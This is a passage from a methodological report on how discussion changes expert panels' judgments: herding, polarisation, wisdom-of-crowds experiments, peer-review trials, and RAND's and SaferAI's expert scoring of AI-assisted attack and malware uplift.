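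### Group polarisation

Discussion often moves the experts' average judgement, usually further in the direction it already leaned. If the experts only moved towards each other, the average would stay where it was. Psychologists call this shift in the average group polarisation, though the term does not mean that the group splits into two camps.

James Stoner found an early case in 1961. He had management students read about people choosing between a safe option and a riskier but more attractive one, and say how good the odds would have to be before they recommended the risk. After discussion, groups generally recommended bigger risks than their members had on average in private. In later experiments, groups that initially leaned towards caution became more cautious.

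There are two main explanations. A group that already leans one way will produce more arguments for that side, and each member is likely to hear some new ones. People may also want to be seen on the side the group seems to favour, and go a little further once they know which side that is. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis found evidence for both explanations, with larger effects for the first.

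Experts can be right to hold a more extreme view after discussion. Suppose two assessors each run a separate test that is right two times in three, and both tests indicate danger. Each should privately put the chance of danger at 67%, and after sharing their results both should raise it to 80%. If they had both read the same test result, they should stay at 67%. Polarisation is therefore reasonable when experts have different evidence, but it is an error when they count the same evidence more than once. This error is a serious worry for AI panels whose members work from the same set of test results.

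### The difference between learning and herding

Experts can make their scores more accurate by taking each other's judgments into account. Suppose an assessor's scores are typically off by one point and a colleague's by half a point, with unrelated errors. The best combination gives the colleague's score a weight of 80%. An assessor who had said 1 and heard the colleague say 3 should therefore move to 2.6. Weighting the scores this way cuts the assessor's typical error from 1 point to 0.45.

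The adjustment that is best for each assessor can still be bad for the panel. Suppose seven weaker assessors all adjust their scores in this way towards their one better-informed colleague. Each of the seven is now much more accurate. But the average of all eight scores is typically off by 0.42 points, compared with 0.34 if nobody had moved, because every score now contains the colleague's error. Banerjee uses the term "herd externality" for the harm people do when they follow others and so deprive the group of their own information. He shows that a group might agree in advance to stop its first few members from seeing anyone else's choice.

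A discussion can lead experts to a shared mistake when they pass on their conclusions without the evidence behind them. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare their model with one in which everybody can see all the earlier signals. In that version, each new signal adds to the shared evidence even if the person who received it goes along with the majority, so a long enough run of contrary signals will change the group's mind.

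Agranov and colleagues had 606 participants guess the colour of an urn over 20 rounds. People who saw only each other's guesses did better than people who saw nothing from the others, but groups of eight did no better than groups of four. When people could also see the balls that the others had drawn, the larger groups did better. Seeing the guesses helped even people who could already see every ball, perhaps because others had done some of the counting for them. Participants relied on the guesses mainly when the balls were nearly evenly split.

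Economists use "herding" in several senses, as *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) points out, and some use it as another word for a cascade. For an expert panel, it helps to distinguish herding from learning, in which experts hear reasons as well as verdicts and each expert's private knowledge still affects the result. Experts herd when they adopt a verdict without the reasons for it and stop using their own evidence.

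The final scores alone can't show which happened. In *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, Çelen and Kariv (2004) separated the two cases by asking participants, after they had seen all the earlier choices but before they received their own signal, how strong that signal would have to be for them to choose one option over the other. A participant is in a cascade only if no signal would change their choice, so someone who agrees with the others but would have switched on strong enough evidence is not in one.

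An organiser could keep a similar record. Before the discussion, each assessor would write down a score, the main facts behind it, and what would change it. The organiser would note in the minutes who spoke when and which facts came up. Afterwards, each assessor would privately record a new score and the reason for any change. Suppose seven assessors move towards the chair's score of 3. They probably learned something if they cite a failed safeguard that only the chair had seen, but they probably herded if none of them mentions a fact that was missing from their own list. The written reasons aren't fully reliable, since people often don't notice what influenced them. Few of Northcraft and Neale's estate agents named the asking price as a main consideration, although it had clearly affected their valuations.

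## Does discussion make a panel more accurate, or only more agreed?

Researchers can measure how discussion affects accuracy by asking questions whose answers they already know. They collect private estimates, let people exchange views, collect new estimates and compare both sets with the truth. Such an experiment can show that discussion makes individuals more accurate without showing that it makes the panel more accurate, as Krogh and Vedelsby's identity implies.

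### Exchanging numbers without reasons

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues recruited 144 students in Zurich for *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). The students sat in separate cubicles in groups of 12 and estimated quantities such as the number of murders registered in Switzerland in 2006. Each student answered six questions five times each. On two questions they saw no one else's answers, on two they saw the group's average after each round, and on two they saw everyone's estimates. The researchers paid students for accuracy, so nobody earned anything by conforming.

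Most students guessed too low, and a few guessed far too high. The average first guess for the number of murders was 838, but the right answer was 198. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean (the average of the logarithms, converted back), which was 174. When students saw other people's answers, their estimates drew much closer together, but the error of the geometric mean did not change significantly. They also grew more confident than students who had not seen other people's answers.

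The paper's title overstates this result, because the groups' answers did not get worse. They improved slightly when students saw the average, probably because a few huge guesses had inflated the average, which then pulled the mostly low estimates upwards. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, points out that if estimates move closer together and the error of their average stays the same, individual errors must have fallen. Farrell's reanalysis of the Zurich data confirmed that they had.

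The range of the estimates did become less useful. The truth is most central among 12 estimates when six lie below it and six above. After students had seen each other's answers, the truth sat about one place closer to the edge of the range. An official who treats the spread of a panel's final scores as the range of plausible answers could therefore miss the right one, and would be more likely to miss it after the panel had conferred.

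*Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) reports a larger experiment with a more encouraging result. The researchers recruited 1,360 people online to make estimates from pictures, such as the number of sweets in a jar. Some people worked alone and could revise their estimates twice. Others belonged to networks of 40 and, before each revision, saw the average estimate of the people they were connected to. In half of the networks everyone had the same number of connections, and in the other half one randomly chosen person had far more than anyone else.

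In the equal networks, the spread of the estimates fell by 43%, the average individual error by 23%, and the error of the group mean by 10%. People who revised alone reduced their individual error by only 3%, and their group means did not improve.

If everyone had given other people's views the same weight, the mean would have stayed put. It improved because people with good first estimates revised them less. Becker describes each revision as

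new estimate = a × own estimate + (1 − a) × average of the estimates seen

where *a* is the weight a person puts on their own view. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people say 100, 130 and 160, so that their mean is 130. If each puts half the weight on their own estimate, they move to 122.5, 130 and 137.5, and the mean is still 130. If the accurate person has a self-weight of 0.9 instead, she moves only to 104.5, and the mean falls to 124. In the experiment, the correlation between the error of a first estimate and the size of the revision was 0.41. It was still 0.25 after the researchers allowed for the fact that people with poor estimates usually had further to move.

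The networks with one prominent member became no more accurate on average, because the group moved toward that member's estimate whether or not it lay in the direction of the truth. The error of the mean fell by 43% when the prominent member's first estimate was on the same side of the group's mean as the truth, and rose by 19% when it was on the other side. The prominent member did not have to be accurate to help. If the truth is 100 and the group's mean is 90, someone who insists on 120 still pulls the mean in the right direction.

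The gain in equal networks may not be dependable. In *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020) later had 100 groups of 20 people exchange numerical estimates over several rounds. The average moved closer to the truth in only 45 groups, a result that chance could easily produce. Groups still improved when their inaccurate members were the most willing to revise their estimates, and got worse when their accurate members were. An organiser who shows assessors each other's scores is therefore relying on the best-informed assessors to be the least willing to change theirs. An expert who is confident outside their own field could make the whole panel less accurate.

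### Talking it over

Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, suspected that the Zurich groups had gained so little because the students never heard the reasons for anyone's estimate. They had undergraduates answer 16 similar questions, discuss each one online for 90 seconds in groups of 8 to 10, and then answer again privately. The second answers were significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions. In one set of groups, the median error for the Earth's circumference fell from 20,500 miles to about 7,100. Students who answered twice without talking did not improve significantly on any question.

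The conversations made most individuals better informed but did not detectably improve the group's average. When Becker and colleagues reanalysed the data from the same chats, they found that the average had moved closer to the truth in 55% of cases, which is not clearly more often than chance.

Becker and colleagues also offered an explanation of when the average will improve. Suppose one talkative member, whose estimate is *H*, ends up with a share *C* of the influence in a panel of *N* people, and the others, whose estimates average *L*, split the rest equally. After the discussion,

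change in the panel's average = (C − 1/N)(H − L)

When members have equal influence, *C* is 1/*N* and the average does not move. Otherwise, the average moves towards the talkative member's estimate. This makes it more accurate if that estimate is on the same side of the average as the truth, unless the average passes the truth and ends up further from it than it started. In the experiments, talkative people were hardly more accurate than quiet ones. If that holds, the chance that a discussion helps is roughly the share of the panel whose initial estimates were on the same side of the average as the truth.

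In a test of this, another 100 groups of 20 discussed a question in a chatroom for three minutes. The average improved in 69% of the groups where most members had started on the same side as the truth, and in 40% of the groups where most had started on the other side. In the earlier student chats, the figures were 66% and 36%. Overall, the new discussions helped in 54% of groups, which again could be due to chance. An experimenter would have concluded that discussion helps or that it does harm depending on which sort of question they happened to pick.

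If eight experts privately estimate the probability that a criminal group could build a certain attack with a model's help, their answers might be 1%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 3% and 40%, which average 6.75%. Seven of the eight answers are below the average, so discussion will probably lower it. That would make the average more accurate if the true figure is 2%, but less accurate if it is 20%. The organiser cannot tell from the scores which case applies.

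The organiser can at least check how the first estimates are distributed. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. For each question, they tested whether people's first answers better fit a bell curve or a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of high values. When influence was concentrated in a few people, groups did better on questions whose answers had a long tail and worse on the others. A few extreme guesses dominate the average of a long-tailed set, but a leader picked at random is unlikely to have made one of them.

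By this reasoning, a dominant member is more dangerous to a panel that gives uplift scores from 0 to 4, which can't have a long tail, than to a panel that estimates the damage from a cyberattack in dollars. But an organiser could handle wild guesses better by taking the median, which stops a few extreme answers from dominating without letting one person decide for everybody.

### Averaging several small discussions

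The most impressive results for discussion come from an experiment that drew on many groups rather than one. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked 5,180 people at a public event to answer eight questions privately, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. The participants then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of them. Afterwards, everyone privately answered all eight again.

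In the 280 groups with complete data, the average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 private first answers. A second chance to think can't explain much of this, because on questions the groups had not discussed, second answers reduced the error by less than 3%. But one group's answer was no better than the average of five people's private answers, and two groups' answers were no better than the average of ten.

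An example with invented numbers shows how both can be true. Suppose private estimates have an upward bias of 1 point and a variance of 4. The average of five people's estimates then has an expected squared error of 1 + 4/5 = 1.8, and adding more people cannot bring it below 1. Suppose discussion halves the bias but leaves each group's answer with a variance of 1.5. One group has an expected squared error of 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75, hardly better than five separate people. The average of four groups' answers has an expected squared error of 0.25 + 1.5/4, or about 0.63, which is lower than averaging any number of private estimates could achieve.

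In the data, group answers were less biased than the average of their members' first estimates. People within a group moved closer together, but the groups moved further apart, as in the example, where the variance rises from 0.8 for five separate people to 1.5 for a group. Discussion seems to have removed some of the error that everyone shared and added some that was specific to each group. Navajas and colleagues also found that, for the same number of second answers, the error was 26% lower when each came from a different group than when five came from each group.

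Less is known about what happened in that minute of conversation. Navajas and colleagues simulated seven simple rules that the groups might have followed, such as taking the median or deferring to the most confident member, and none was as accurate as the real groups. In a follow-up with 100 people in a laboratory, participants said that sharing arguments had contributed most to their decisions, rating it 7.7 on a scale from 0 to 10. These are self-reports, so they deserve some caution. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), a paper on how people might supervise AI systems, already cites the study in support of using panels of only three or four human judges, which are quicker to run than large ones.

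### Forecasters in teams

Forecasting political events is closer to estimating the chance of an attack than guessing the height of a tower is. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) tested teamwork over two years on 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a given date. In the first year, they randomly assigned volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree, to forecast alone, alone but able to see the distribution of other people's forecasts, or in online teams of up to 25.

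Each forecaster received a Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. A forecast of 90% scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. Teams did best, and people who could see other forecasts did better than people who worked alone. Among forecasters who had no probability training, scores in the last week before a question closed were 0.31 for people working alone, 0.30 for those who could see other forecasts, and 0.22 for teams. In the first week of a question, the three groups had been almost level, at 0.44, 0.42 and 0.42. In the second year, though, teams led from the first week.

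Mellers and colleagues concluded that the results "strongly disconfirm the expectations of pro-independence theorists". Their comparison doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because they scored individuals rather than the pooled forecast. Team members could have improved their scores just by moving towards each other, in which case averaging their separate forecasts would have worked just as well.

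Moving towards the middle may explain part of the teams' advantage, but probably not all of it, because people who could see the spread of other forecasts had the same chance to do so and gained less than the teams did. Team members who wrote more comments were also more accurate, although keen forecasters may do more of everything. The teams also received extra training in how to criticise each other's reasoning and hold each other to high standards of evidence, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

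The top 2% of forecasters from the first year worked in elite teams in the second. Their last-week forecasts scored 0.07, against 0.16 for ordinary teams. But they also made 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6, and none of them worked alone for comparison, so it is unclear how much of their success came from discussion. Teamwork also didn't help with every surprise. One question asked whether there would be a fatal clash in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011, and a Chinese fisherman then killed a South Korean coastguard officer. Trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone.

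### Delphi and IDEA

Formal elicitation procedures try to keep the exchange of reasons while limiting any one person's influence. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on one such procedure, the Delphi method, in 1999. Delphi panels were more accurate than the average of separate judgments in twelve studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons and less accurate in one, with two ties. Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage over other structured procedures. They also warned that the laboratory versions differed from the method its inventors intended, particularly in the panellists' expertise and the feedback they received.

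A count of wins is weak evidence because it treats small and large improvements alike. Still, a count of twelve to two makes it unlikely that contact between panellists always harms accuracy. The kind of feedback may matter too. Gürçay and colleagues cite a 1974 experiment by Best in which a Delphi group that received both numbers and reasons was more accurate than one that received only numbers.

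Anca Hanea and colleagues tested the IDEA protocol on geopolitical forecasts and reported in 2017 that the private estimates people gave after discussion were generally better than their first ones. Victoria Hemming and colleagues applied the protocol to ecology in 2018. They asked 76 people with varying knowledge of the Great Barrier Reef, divided into eight groups, to estimate 14 quantities that nobody could yet know, then checked the estimates against the results. Pooling made the estimates much more accurate, and discussion improved both the individual and the pooled estimates somewhat, partly by clearing up ambiguous wording. This is better evidence about AI panels than a trivia quiz, since the questions were about the future and many participants knew the field. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of discussion from the effect of reconsidering the question, but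 in the experiments that did have a control group, reconsidering alone improved accuracy very little.

### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the conflict between studies disappears when individual accuracy is separated from the accuracy of the group's average. Every experiment that measured individuals found that they became more accurate after learning what others thought. Findings on the average are mixed, and differences in how influence was distributed explain much of the variation. When people only see each other's estimates on a screen, nobody has much influence, so the average tends to change little in accuracy. In a free conversation, one person can sway the whole group, so the average can improve or worsen by more.

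Parts of the theory still lack firm evidence. Becker and colleagues predicted that exchanging numerical estimates would beat discussion when most members started on the wrong side, and that discussion would do better when most started on the right side. In their new experiment, both differences were in the predicted direction, but one could easily have been due to chance and the other fell just short of statistical significance. They measured influence by counting chat messages, which misses the person who speaks once and settles the matter. They also could not show statistically that discussion had a bigger effect in groups where a few people did most of the talking.

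The effect of discussion probably also depends on the type of task. Navajas and colleagues note that some researchers think people should share reasons when they solve a problem, but only numbers when they predict something. This is plausible because one person can often demonstrate the solution to a problem. If an assessor notices that an attack plan uses a chemical that destroys the sample, the others can check this and will usually accept it, whereas nobody can demonstrate that the chance of an attack is 3% and not 6%. But the forecasting tournament is evidence against a strict division, because team members who exchanged news and arguments made better predictions than people who saw only numbers. Predictions often depend on facts that somebody can look up, and discussion can correct mistakes about those facts even when it can't settle the final figure.

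### Would a second panel agree?

Nobody can look up the right score for a research proposal or, in most cases, for an AI system. Researchers who study such judgments therefore give the same material to two panels that do not communicate and see whether they reach the same result. If the results differ, the gap sets a minimum for the error. For example, if one panel gives an uplift score of 1 and the other gives 3, at least one of them is wrong by a point or more. Panels that agree may still both be wrong, since they may share a bias.

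A few studies have applied this test to reviewers, and discussion did poorly. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2000 study by Hofer and colleagues in which pairs of reviewers judged the quality of medical care. Discussion raised agreement within each pair, but reviewers from different pairs agreed no more than before. The members of each pair had evidently settled on a shared answer without getting closer to one that other competent reviewers would reach.

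In 2012, Mikael Fogelholm and colleagues had two panels review the same 65 medical research grant proposals. They measured agreement between the panels with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.23 after discussion and also 0.23 when the researchers instead averaged each panel's private scores, so by this measure discussion did not improve agreement between the panels.

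In a 2017 study, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues gave the same pool of grant applications to four mock panels of experienced reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health. Discussion increased agreement within panels but reduced agreement between them. In recordings of the meetings, reviewers often discussed what the scores meant and challenged colleagues whose written criticism seemed harsher than their score. This may explain the result, because such talk can make scoring consistent within a panel while leaving different panels with different scales.

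The same could easily happen with uplift ratings. One panel might agree that a model should get a 2 if it saves an expert a week, and another that it must save a month. Each panel's ratings would then be consistent, but a reader comparing the two panels' scores for different models could think one model was more dangerous when the panels had only defined the scale differently.

However, greater disagreement between panels does not prove that discussion made their judgments worse. Navajas and colleagues found that groups also moved further apart on questions with known answers, yet the average across groups became more accurate. Discussion can reduce an error that all panels share while adding errors specific to each. Nobody can check the shared error in grant review, so the grant-review studies cannot rule out that discussion reduced it. They do show that one panel's consensus is a poor guide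 to what another panel would have said, and most organisations that commission an assessment have only one panel.

### A trial of who speaks first

Panels' judgments could diverge because each panel follows whoever opens the discussion. Stelmakh and colleagues tested this at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning, where reviewers submit written reviews and scores before they discuss a paper online. They selected 1,544 papers that seemed near the borderline for acceptance and on which the reviewers disagreed. For 755 of them, chosen at random, they asked the most positive reviewer to start the discussion and later asked the most negative one to join in. For the other 789, they reversed the order. The reviewers did not know about the experiment.

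The requests worked, since the reviewers who opened the discussion had initially given an average score of 4.03 in the first set of papers and 2.76 in the second, on a scale from 1 to 6. If reviewers herded behind the opening speaker, the conference should have accepted more papers from the first set, but it accepted 21% of the first set and 25% of the second. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The 95% confidence interval for the difference in acceptance rate (first set minus second) was −8 to +1 percentage points.

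The trial found no evidence of herding behind the first speaker, and it was large enough to make a substantial effect unlikely in that setting. Not everyone complied with the request about who should speak first, which dilutes the measured effect. The most positive reviewer opened 53% of the discussions in the first set and 9% in the second, a difference of 44 points. After adjusting for this, the upper end of the interval is still only about two percentage points for the papers where the request changed who went first.

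The reviewers converged. The standard deviation of the scores for a paper, initially about 1.1, fell by 0.23 in one set and 0.21 in the other, while the average score stayed almost exactly where private scoring had put it. Reviewers who opened the discussion with a positive view lowered their scores a little, those who opened with a negative view raised theirs a little, and the other reviewers moved towards them. Lorenz and colleagues saw the same pattern in Zurich, but these reviewers were experts judging work in their own field.

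Earlier, smaller experiments had found that the first proposal in a discussion has unusual influence. In most of them, though, the first speakers had chosen to go first, and may have been more forceful or better informed than the rest. Stelmakh and colleagues also suggest that reviewers who have already written down an opinion may be anchored to it. If so, collecting private scores before a meeting protects a panel from the first speaker's influence as well as giving the organiser a record. The trial could not confirm this, because every reviewer had written a review in advance. It also studied short written exchanges, about four messages per paper, rather than a day-long meeting in person with a famous colleague, and it did not measure whether the conference accepted the right papers.

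### From trivia to AI risk

Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from experiments in which students, online workers and audience members answered questions about borders, buildings and jars of sweets. Some of it should carry over to AI assessment. In nearly every experiment, participants' answers converged, among both lay people and experts, whether or not the average improved. So if a developer reports that its experts' scores converged after a meeting, this would probably have happened even if the scores had not become more accurate.

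The size of the gains is much less likely to transfer. People guessing the height of a tower each know different things, which they can pool in a minute's conversation. Members of a panel assessing an AI system have often all read the same test report, so they may have less to tell each other, and if the report is misleading, they will probably reassure each other about it. But a panel that combines a virologist with someone who has watched novices use the model has far more to gain from talking than a group in a trivia experiment.

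Most of these experiments also paid participants for accuracy and put them among strangers, often anonymous ones, whereas specialists in a small field know each other's reputations and may need each other's goodwill. Becker and colleagues think status and established relationships could concentrate influence more strongly than talkativeness did among their anonymous participants. If so, discussion would change the accuracy of real panels more, for better or for worse.

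Teams in the tournament also gradually learned from their members' scores whose judgment to trust, since questions stayed open for only about three months on average. A panel can get similar feedback on AI questions that events will soon settle, such as whether criminals will use a particular technique within six months. It gets no such feedback on the probability of a catastrophe, so a confident member can be wrong for a whole career without anyone finding out.

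Peer review is the closest comparison for ratings, and two groups of experts at one AI workshop diverged in much the same way as the grant panels. None of these experiments tested whether people find more failures together, because every participant was answering a question someone else had posed. Few AI assessments have a second panel judge the same material, a check that was very revealing in grant review. The RAND study had a single panel, with four people scoring each side of the attack plans, so its readers cannot know how different the scores would have been with another four.

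## What changed when experts scored AI risks alone and then together?

Few researchers who ask experts about AI risks keep both the answers each expert gave alone and those they gave after a discussion. Mouton and colleagues collected both at RAND, as did Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, a pilot study by the research organisation SaferAI. In both studies the experts changed their answers after they talked. Nobody knows the right answers, so the records can help explain why the answers changed but can't show whether they became more accurate.

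### RAND's two-day meeting

RAND's adjudicators scored attack plans from 15 teams of three people. RAND mainly compared eight teams that had a language model and the internet with four that had only the internet. The other three teams all had a model and unusual mixes of skills. The findings about those 2023 models are out of date, but the changes in the experts' scores are still informative.

All the team members came from RAND or the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, as did four of the eight adjudicators. Those four may have been scoring their colleagues' work.

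On the nine-point scale, 1 meant a wholly unworkable plan and 9 a flawless one. Mouton and colleagues averaged the four biologists' scores and the four security experts' scores, then took the square root of the product of the two averages. With this formula, a plan scores lower if one group rates it high and the other rates it low than if both give it a middling rating. For example, averages of 3 and 3 give a score of 3, while averages of 5 and 1 give about 2.2.

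At the meeting, the lowest scorer spoke first on each plan and the highest scorer second. The others then added points that nobody had raised, and everyone rescored the plan.

The second scores for the 14 plans discussed at the meeting were more than 0.50 points lower on average, roughly as if half the scores had dropped by a full point and the rest had stayed the same. Mouton and colleagues described the changes as modest, which is fair on a nine-point scale. But the drop was more than twice the 0.22-point difference between plans written with and without a model (p = 0.64).

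If the meeting took half a point off every plan's score, it had no effect on the comparison between the two kinds of team. It affected the comparison only if it lowered the scores of one kind of plan more than the other. Suppose the eight plans written with a model lost 0.6 points each and the other four lost 0.3, an average of 0.5 across all twelve. The plans written with a model would then have been ahead by 0.08 points before the meeting and behind by 0.22 after it. Neither difference would have meant much, since the study could detect only differences of about one point. RAND published the final scores but not the first ones, so outsiders can't check whether both kinds of plan lost equally.

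A general drop in scores matters more when someone compares them with a fixed standard. Mouton and colleagues reported that no plan was satisfactory, which required a score of at least 7. The best plan to go through the meeting ended with 5.11, so adding back half a point would not change that conclusion. But a developer might have decided to delay a model if any plan scored above 4.5. Only one of the 14 plans scored above 4.5 after the meeting, whereas three would have done so before it if every plan had lost exactly half a point.

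The drop also matters when comparing plans that went through a meeting with plans that didn't. One of the extra teams, whose members were highly experienced with language models, started and finished late. Two biologists and two security experts scored its plan, but the plan didn't go through the formal adjudication. It received 5.24, the highest score of all 15. Subtracting the 0.50 drop leaves 4.74, which would put it second, behind the plan with 5.11.

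Nobody can know how a meeting would have affected this plan. Its lead was only 0.13 points, and fewer experts had scored it. If each expert is typically off by one point and their errors are unrelated, the average of four scores is still typically off by half a point.

Mouton and colleagues, who mentioned the missing adjudication themselves, found no support in the chat logs or in conversations with the late team for the idea that it came first because of its skill with AI models. They concluded that the make-up of a team seemed to matter more than access to a model. The correction doesn't change that conclusion, because the team's 4.74 is still more than a point above the score of the next-best plan for the same scenario.

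### Why might the scores have fallen?

If RAND's experts had only moved closer to one another's scores, their average would have stayed about the same, as it did among the conference reviewers whom Stelmakh and colleagues studied. RAND's average fell, so something else must have lowered it.

Scores may have dropped in the meeting because the experts told each other about flaws. RAND defined the points on its scale by how many flaws a plan had and how serious they were, so an expert who missed a flaw would score the plan too high. Suppose each plan has one flaw worth a point, and each of four experts has an even chance of noticing it alone. Scoring alone, they deduct half a point on average. In the meeting, all four hear about the flaw if at least one of them has noticed it, which happens 15 times in 16, so the average deduction rises to 0.94 points. Scores therefore fall by 0.44 points, close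 to the drop RAND observed, because the experts have learned about a real flaw.

The speaking order could have had the same effect even if no one learned anything. The lowest scorer opened every discussion, so the panel always heard an argument for a low score first. Suppose four experts privately give 3, 4, 4 and 5. If two of them lower their scores by a point to be closer to the opening speaker, the scores become 3, 3, 4 and 4, and the average falls from 4 to 3.5.

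RAND's unpublished first scores could help distinguish these explanations. If the experts were following the lowest scorer, scores would hardly have fallen on plans where everybody agreed from the start, but if they were pooling flaws, scores could have fallen on those plans too, because four experts can all give a 5 for different reasons. Mouton and colleagues noticed that identical scores can hide different reasons, and suggested splitting their two broad criteria into narrower ones. If the lowest scorers often went lower still, that would also be a sign of learning, since they had nobody below them to follow.

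Mouton and colleagues report that the adjudicators generally agreed on most plans before they met. This is weak evidence that scores fell because the adjudicators learned from the discussion, since a low scorer can't pull the others down far if their scores are already close. However, experts who differ by a point or two might still count as being in general agreement. Some of the drop may also have come from adjudicators reconsidering on their own, since no comparison group scored the plans twice without meeting. Organisers of a future study could toss a coin for each plan to decide whether the lowest or the highest scorer speaks first.

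To save time, Mouton and colleagues proposed that future adjudicators discuss in depth only the plans on which their scores differ greatly. This would repeat the late plan's problem on a larger scale. If discussion tends to lower scores, the plans that experts agreed on would keep their higher scores and look more dangerous than the plans they discussed. To measure the drop, an organiser could also have the experts discuss a few of the agreed plans, chosen at random.

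### Two groups at SaferAI's workshop

In SaferAI's pilot, Murray and colleagues asked experts for the probability that a cybercrime group would succeed in creating malware with a language model's help. They described the model by the hardest task it could solve from Cybench, a set of hacking-competition tasks that researchers use to test AI. The five tasks they chose had taken the fastest human teams between seven minutes and five and a half hours. All the experts started from the same 25% chance of success for a group without a model, a figure that came from professional forecasters in another study.

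The experts met online for two hours and worked in two groups. Murray and colleagues put people from the same organisation in different groups and made sure each group had members from the public and private sectors. For each puzzle, the experts spent seven and a half minutes reading about it and writing down an estimate, five minutes discussing it within their group, and two and a half minutes revising their estimates.

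Nine experts took part, but only five complete sets of estimates remain. Two left after the first hour, and Murray and colleagues dropped two others who had misread the question. The table shows these estimates in per cent and the gap between the two groups' averages in percentage points.

| Fastest human team's time | Group A: first → revised | Group B: first → revised | Gap: first → revised |
|---|---|---|---|
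| 7 minutes | 30, 35, 27 → 28, 28, 28 | 25, 25.5 → 25.5, 25.5 | 5.4 → 2.5 |
| 42 minutes | 55, 35, 42 → 45, 35, 45 | 27, 30 → 27, 28 | 15.5 → 14.2 |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40, 30, 50 → 40, 32, 45 | 30, 30 → 30, 30 | 10.0 → 9.0 |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55, 40, 60 → 60, 55, 60 | 35, 32 → 33, 33 | 18.2 → 25.3 |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 65, 70, 75 → 70, 70, 75 | 37, 38 → 38, 38 | 32.5 → 33.7 |

On the fourth puzzle, discussion brought estimates closer together within each group but moved the two groups further apart. The range of estimates fell from 20 points to 5 in Group A and from 3 points to zero in Group B, while the gap between the groups' averages grew from about 18 points to 25. Grant-review panels had shown much the same pattern.

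Each group settled on its own rationale. Group A reasoned that many cybercrime groups have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve hard technical problems would greatly improve their chances. It also thought the harder puzzles came close to real malware development. Group B reasoned that a competition puzzle is an isolated problem, whereas real attackers face many connected problems at once. It added that few people know how to use a model effectively.

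The two rationales are largely compatible. Criminals may badly need technical help, as Group A thought, and a model's success at puzzles may still be weak evidence of how much it would help them, as Group B thought. An expert who heard both arguments might have chosen a figure in between.

At least one expert in Group A had already thought of Group B's argument, though. On the second puzzle, this expert wrote that the challenge was a "toy" example and that the model would be less effective on more complex programs. On the fourth, the same expert found the puzzle more realistic than the earlier ones and gave 55%, apparently having decided that the objection mattered less for the harder puzzles.

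If both groups were answering the same question, the 33.7-point gap on the last puzzle means that at least one group's average was wrong by about 17 points or more. Pooling the estimates hides this problem. The five final estimates average 58%, although nobody gave a figure between 38% and 70%. Treating these estimates as independent gives their average a standard error of 8.3 points. But by then the members of each group had discussed all five puzzles together, for about 25 minutes in total. If only the two group averages count as independent, the standard error is about twice as large.

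### Did the discussions drive the groups apart?

The widening gap on the fourth puzzle was not typical. Discussion brought the group averages slightly closer together on the first three puzzles and moved them about one point apart on the last. Together, the five discussions widened the gap by only 3 points. Most of the final 34-point gap came from the estimates experts wrote down before discussing each puzzle.

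After the first puzzle, however, the initial estimates were no longer separate judgments, because the experts had heard their group discuss the earlier puzzles. On the last puzzle, a member of Group B began the note beside an initial estimate with "From discussion" and wrote that they should think more about whether a puzzle resembled a real network and less about whether it was hard. So the discussions may have widened the gap between the groups in a way that the revisions don't show, by changing how people approached the next puzzle.

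The groups may also have differed from the start. On the first puzzle, before any discussion, all three people in Group A gave higher estimates than both people in Group B. This proves little, because if five people with different estimates were assigned to these groups at random, one group's estimates would all be higher than the other's one time in five. One of the experts who left early also breaks the pattern, having first given 75% in Group B. Still, Group A may have started with people who were more impressed by language models, and harder puzzles would have given them more reason to be impressed.

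In groups this small, one person can account for much of the result. On the fourth puzzle, one member of Group A raised their estimate from 40% to 55%, which accounts for 5 of the 7 points by which the gap widened. The order of the puzzles may also have exaggerated the differences. Some participants said they felt inclined to raise their estimate each time because the puzzles kept getting harder.

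Murray and colleagues could remove the numbers given by the two experts who misread the question, but not the effect of anything they had said to the rest of their group. Discussion in the IDEA protocol is meant partly to clear up ambiguous wording, but it evidently hadn't corrected the two experts' misunderstanding.

Other participants asked how well defended the target was, how much time the criminals had, and whether the model could solve a puzzle every time or only once. People who assumed different answers could give different estimates without anyone being wrong. Part of the gap between the groups may therefore exist because they were answering slightly different questions.

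### Learning or herding at the workshop

The best evidence of learning comes from the expert in Group B who gave 75% on the first puzzle, when the other two estimates in the table for that group were about 25%. This expert changed the estimate to 30% after the discussion, then gave 25.1% as a first estimate on the second, harder puzzle. Someone who had only given in to the group might have gone back to a high figure when next estimating alone. This expert had more probably misunderstood the task, and the discussion cleared it up.

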